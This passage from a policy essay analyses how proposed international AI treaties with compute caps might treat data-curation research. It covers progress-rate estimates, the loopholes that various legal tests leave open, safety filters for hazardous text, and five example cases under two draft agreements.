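| 2 | 32 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 23 days |
| 3 | 243 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| 6 | 7,776 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2 hours |
| 9 | 59,049 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 18 minutes |

After five years at the threefold rate, anyone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could train a model in three days that is as good as the best one the ceiling allowed at the start. The run would use less than half the reporting threshold, so it would not have to be reported. A developer who used the full 10^24 FLOP could train a model that would take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. To keep capabilities at their starting level, the parties would have to lower the ceiling below today's reporting threshold.

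At the data-only rate, regulators would have to lower the cap only to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still 13 times the reporting threshold. They could probably keep up by revising the cap every year or two.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to restrict data work alone. If the threefold rate includes a factor of 1.51 from data, and the two parts multiply, everything else contributes a factor of 3 ÷ 1.51, or 1.99, a year, which would lower the compute needed 31-fold in five years. But the split is uncertain, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the progress might come from better data. If data accounted for two thirds of the threefold rate on a logarithmic scale, it would lower the compute needed 39-fold in five years, and everything else would lower it only 6-fold.

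All of these figures assume that past rates of progress would continue under a cap, which they may not. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the training budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and that most of the gains they traced increase with the size of the run. A cap stops that growth. If the scale-dependent 88 per cent of progress stopped with it, the threefold annual rate would fall to 3^0.12, or 1.14, and the cap would weaken by a factor of only 1.9 in five years. That is surely too optimistic, since researchers under a cap would look for methods that suit small runs.

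A research ban would slow progress too. Scher guesses informally that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell in proportion to effort, a tenth of the effort would erode the cap by a factor of 3^0.5, or about 1.7, in five years. But people tend to pursue the most promising ideas first, so a tenth of the effort would probably produce more than a tenth of the progress, and AI agents could replace many of the missing researchers.

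The data-only rate comes from runs of at most 10^19 FLOP and from easy tests, so applying it at 10^24 FLOP is a long extrapolation. The rate may also fall. Patel and Han describe curation as using up a finite stock, because most of their corpora are subsets of Common Crawl, and *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) predicts that the easy gains from data will slow. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain found could be evidence against a slowdown, if better data caused much of it.

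Some estimates are far higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls, which is the rate that matters for a cap. Sixtyfold progress each year for five years would cut a run of 10^24 FLOP to about one second on a single H100, so that rate can't last five years, even if it held over a short period. A participant in the paper's discussion also argues that the drop in compute needed to reach a given benchmark score overstates real progress.

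### Arguments for and against restriction

The book-site treaty restricts every improvement in method. Scher and colleagues make the best argument for going that far, although their own rule is narrower. They argue that research can undermine a cap through steady small gains, rare jumps like the transformer that come with little warning, and new approaches to AI that need far less compute. A rule against all improvements covers most of this, and nobody has to measure how large a gain is. The argument is weaker for data work than for architecture research, because curation has mostly produced steady gains. The best-supported figure for a single well-known filter, 2 to 2.6, is well below the transformer's 7.2.

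Such a rule also covers someone who writes a better test for cookie notices. The Research Controls division could class trivial work as controlled and let it continue under supervision, but supervising it would be expensive. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, about 70,000 people at the main conferences, and at least several million with basic technical knowledge of AI, which is enough to clean web text.

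Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. They hope theirs would do negligible damage outside AI, so their rule covers only large and general gains. Small gains could still accumulate, though the whitelist would keep unapproved methods out of runs above 10^22 FLOP. That protection works only while smaller runs are harmless, and at the threefold rate they would not stay harmless for long.

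A milder policy would put all data research in the controlled class and prohibit none of it. Neither draft does this, but Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, defends a similar approach to frontier AI in general. Caputo wants more transparency from developers and more expertise inside governments. Where there are too many companies to watch, regulators would monitor each area of progress instead, because there are probably fewer routes to better models than companies pursuing them. A regulator could then measure each year's progress in data curation and lower the cap to match. But monitoring alone doesn't slow progress, and if the regulator reacts a year late, the cap will already have weakened by a year's progress. Caputo also warns that governments could abuse the power to monitor a technology in detail.

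Miotti's draft does not restrict research and instead relies on a compute ceiling that the parties can lower. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to judge how large and broad a filter's gain is. If data were the only thing improving, this policy could work for about a decade. With other progress included, the parties would soon have to lower the ceiling to cover clusters that nobody can find, as Barnett objected.

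Pachocki, at OpenAI, would limit results instead. Developers would agree not to push pretraining loss below a given level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A better data filter would help a developer reach that limit sooner but would not let it go further. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase thinks loss is a better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency gains.

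Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train. Those methods would not let anyone pass the limit while it was in force, but progress could be abrupt once developers lifted it. If gw is right that OpenAI's 2026 models combined two years of accumulated research, they are an example of such abrupt progress.

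Caputo rejects restrictions on research except in extremely narrow and dangerous domains, arguing that regulators would struggle to know which ideas to restrict, registration would burden researchers, and the ideas would leak anyway. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, with little information about how that model worked. American controls on encryption are a discouraging precedent. The United States classed encryption as a munition in 1954 but had dropped most of its export controls by 2000, after activists printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts and a federal court ruled that source code was protected speech.

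Scher and colleagues prefer the precedent of nuclear secrecy. Since 1946, American law has automatically classified information about nuclear weapon design, even when private citizens produce it. They also argue that a ban doesn't need to stop everyone, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. But the nuclear comparison is weak for data work, because a list of good example pages is useful to anyone with a few chips, while a bomb design is of little use without enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues also concede that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure, and that governments could misuse verification tools to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Caputo's case is therefore especially strong against bans on filters and mixtures, but it offers no way to stop a cap from becoming less effective over time.

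### Tests a judge could apply

If a rule restricted any method with a compute-equivalent gain above 1.5, a developer with a gain of 2.5 could publish it in three parts with gains of about 1.36 each, all below the limit. Six unrelated teams that each published a gain of 1.2 could together reach a gain of almost 3 without trying to evade the rule. A developer could also report the gain on whichever test put it below the limit.

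A regulator could apply the limit to the product of all gains in a year, but small gains are hard to measure. If ten times the compute adds 5 points to an average score, a gain of 1.1 adds only 0.2 points. Given the random variation measured in the Apple study, a reviewer would need about eleven runs on each corpus to tell that gain from zero with reasonable confidence. The product would also overstate the total where gains overlap, as Patel and Han's did. The rule would also penalise whichever team happened to publish as the total reached the limit.

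A more reliable approach would be to train models once a year with the best public methods and compare them with models trained on a fixed old corpus. This would measure the accumulated gain directly and show how far to lower the cap. It would miss gains from private methods and would not determine which method to restrict.

A generality test would exempt narrow gains, but developers can build a general gain out of narrow parts, as the version of BETR aimed at 39 benchmarks showed. If 39 teams each published a data selection aimed at one benchmark, each might pass as narrow, and anyone could merge them. The test would also wrongly exempt narrow gains in hacking or AI research.

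A restriction could instead cover only new methods, as the MIRI whitelist does for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Nobody would have to estimate a method's gain, and inspectors could apply the rule to declared runs. But it is hard to decide what counts as a method. DCLM got better results from an old text-classification program just by changing its positive training examples. A whitelist that approves the program with any examples would allow such gains, while one that approves only particular examples would need a new entry for every medical or Romanian variant.

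Developers could also rush to publish papers before the agreement took effect, or present old logs to show that they already used a private method. Even a perfect freeze would leave existing methods available, so a covert team that had never filtered its text could still download DCLM's classifier and get the full benefit.

An intent test would classify work by the researchers' reasons for doing it. This would protect an honest privacy project, but other researchers could relabel their work to avoid the restriction. A filter that saves 30 per cent of training compute also saves roughly 30 per cent of the energy, so its developer could present it as environmental research, while a student who candidly wrote "more efficient pretraining" on a grant application would be restricted. A filter's positive examples and the tests used to choose between its variants are better evidence of purpose than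 a project's title. But a filter saves the same compute whatever its developer intended, so intent is more useful for setting a penalty than for classifying the work.

A limit on experiment size is simple to state but too coarse for data research. To cover FineWeb's test models, a regulator would have to lower the reporting threshold from 10^22 to below 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 reaches in about three and a half days. The lower threshold would also cover many student projects, yet it would still miss RegMix's proxy runs, which use about 6 × 10^15 FLOP each.

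Publication is the easiest act to observe. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations submit results for review before publishing them, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start with publication and funding. Restricting publication would mainly burden universities and open projects, because the leading companies already publish less than they did. Regulators would also lose much of their knowledge of the field. A developer could avoid the rule by releasing a filtered corpus without describing the filter. Anyone could then train on the corpus or use its pages as positive examples for a new classifier.

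A judge could start by checking whether a team applied a known method with its published examples and settings, which takes little work. If it did, the review could end there. Only a new method, or a known one with new examples, would need its gain measured on held-out tests, and the regulator could reserve the full protocol for gains that look large.

### Filters that remove dangerous text

Developers use similar classifiers to remove dangerous or illegal text from a corpus. Scher mentions that developers already remove child sexual abuse material and that outside parties typically don't verify this. A ban on new classifiers could make models more dangerous if it made no exception for this filtering.

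In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of filtering by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats from the data. The filtered models lost much of the targeted knowledge and did no worse on unrelated tests. They also substantially resisted relearning that knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

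Filtering would probably work less well against hacking than against knowledge about particular pathogens, which is easier to isolate in specific documents. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, so a model can probably learn much of it from code that no safety filter would remove.

On a plain reading, neither draft restricts a filter whose only effect is to lower a capability. But removing hazardous pages may also remove a good deal of junk, which could raise scores on other tests. A developer could also call an ordinary quality filter a safety filter by counting spam and misinformation as harms. An exemption should therefore require results showing that the dangerous skill fell and that scores on unrelated held-out tests did not rise by more than chance. A filter that raised those scores would need the same review as any other.

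Publishing the filter is a separate question, because someone could use a classifier built to remove dangerous text to collect it instead. Caputo suggests that a government or private body could hold certain sensitive data and give access only to vetted researchers. The same arrangement would suit a hazard classifier and its positive examples.

The compute rules would also affect this research. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on roughly half a trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors would have to approve each run in writing, and the filter might first need to be whitelisted. Slow approval could delay safety filters more than the ban on research would.

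### Five cases under the two drafts

The table gives the most likely classification of each case under the wording of the two articles. "Restricted" covers both controlled and prohibited research.

| Data work | Book-site treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| New general filter, 2.5-fold gain on held-out tasks | Restricted | Probably restricted |
| Mixture that helps only one test suite | Disputed | Not restricted, unless the suite tests a general or dangerous ability |
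| Quality filter for a smaller language | Disputed | Not restricted |
| Deduplication for privacy | Restricted only if the method is new and saves compute | Not restricted |
| Filter for hazardous text | Not restricted, unless it improves something else | Not restricted, but may need a place on the whitelist |

The general filter is the clearest case. Its gain equals ten months of progress at the threefold rate, or more than two years at the data-only rate. At the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, it would let a developer match a run two and a half times as large. A judge could argue that "dramatically" implies a gain nearer the transformer's 7.2-fold. Under that reading, a developer could introduce two such filters in succession, for a combined gain of up to 6.25-fold, so the stricter reading seems better. It is harder to choose between prohibiting the work and only monitoring it, and a judge might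 reasonably prefer monitoring if the developer has already published the filter.

The dispute over the mixture is about what counts as an improved method. Under the book-site treaty, one judge could treat a higher score on any benchmark suite as a better capability, while another could treat the new proportions as the output of an existing, unchanged search method. Under the MIRI agreement, the subject of the tests matters more. A mixture that helps only with trivia would be allowed, but one that helps only with tests of AI research could count as a step towards superintelligence. A mixture that helps with mathematics falls somewhere between the two.

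Negoiță and colleagues' Romanian filter shows why filtering work on smaller languages is difficult to classify. They borrowed FineWeb-Edu's rating scale but trained one classifier to predict each page's topic, format and reading level as well as its educational value. It did better on Romanian tests than JQL, an earlier filtering method designed to work in any language. A judge could call this a known method applied to Romanian text, or a new method that might also work in English. Testing the same design on English text would help settle which it is. Training a 7-billion-parameter model further on their 6.4 billion tokens took only about 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

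A freeze could also be unfair to speakers of other languages, because English speakers already have good public filters and would keep their advantage. Under the MIRI agreement, a judge should probably allow a filter that only brings Romanian closer to the level of English, since it does little to advance general abilities.

For deduplication done for privacy, the judge must first decide whether the developer invented anything or only ran known software such as MinHash. A new variant that prevents memorization and cuts compute by 7 per cent would fall under the book-site treaty, whatever its purpose. The Research Controls division could put it in the controlled class, and few judges would want to prohibit it. The MIRI agreement would not restrict it, since an efficiency gain of about 1.08 times is not dramatic.

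The hazard filter is harder to classify if it also raises general scores a little. Suppose it halves a model's score on dangerous biology and brings a compute-equivalent gain of 1.05 on everything else. The book-site treaty has no provision for weighing the two effects, so a strict judge would restrict the filter. A more lenient judge could argue that the treaty is meant to stop research that advances the frontier of AI capabilities, and that this filter makes the resulting models safer. The filter would pass under the MIRI agreement, but if its gain were 2.5, it would need the same scrutiny as the general filter, however much dangerous knowledge it removed.
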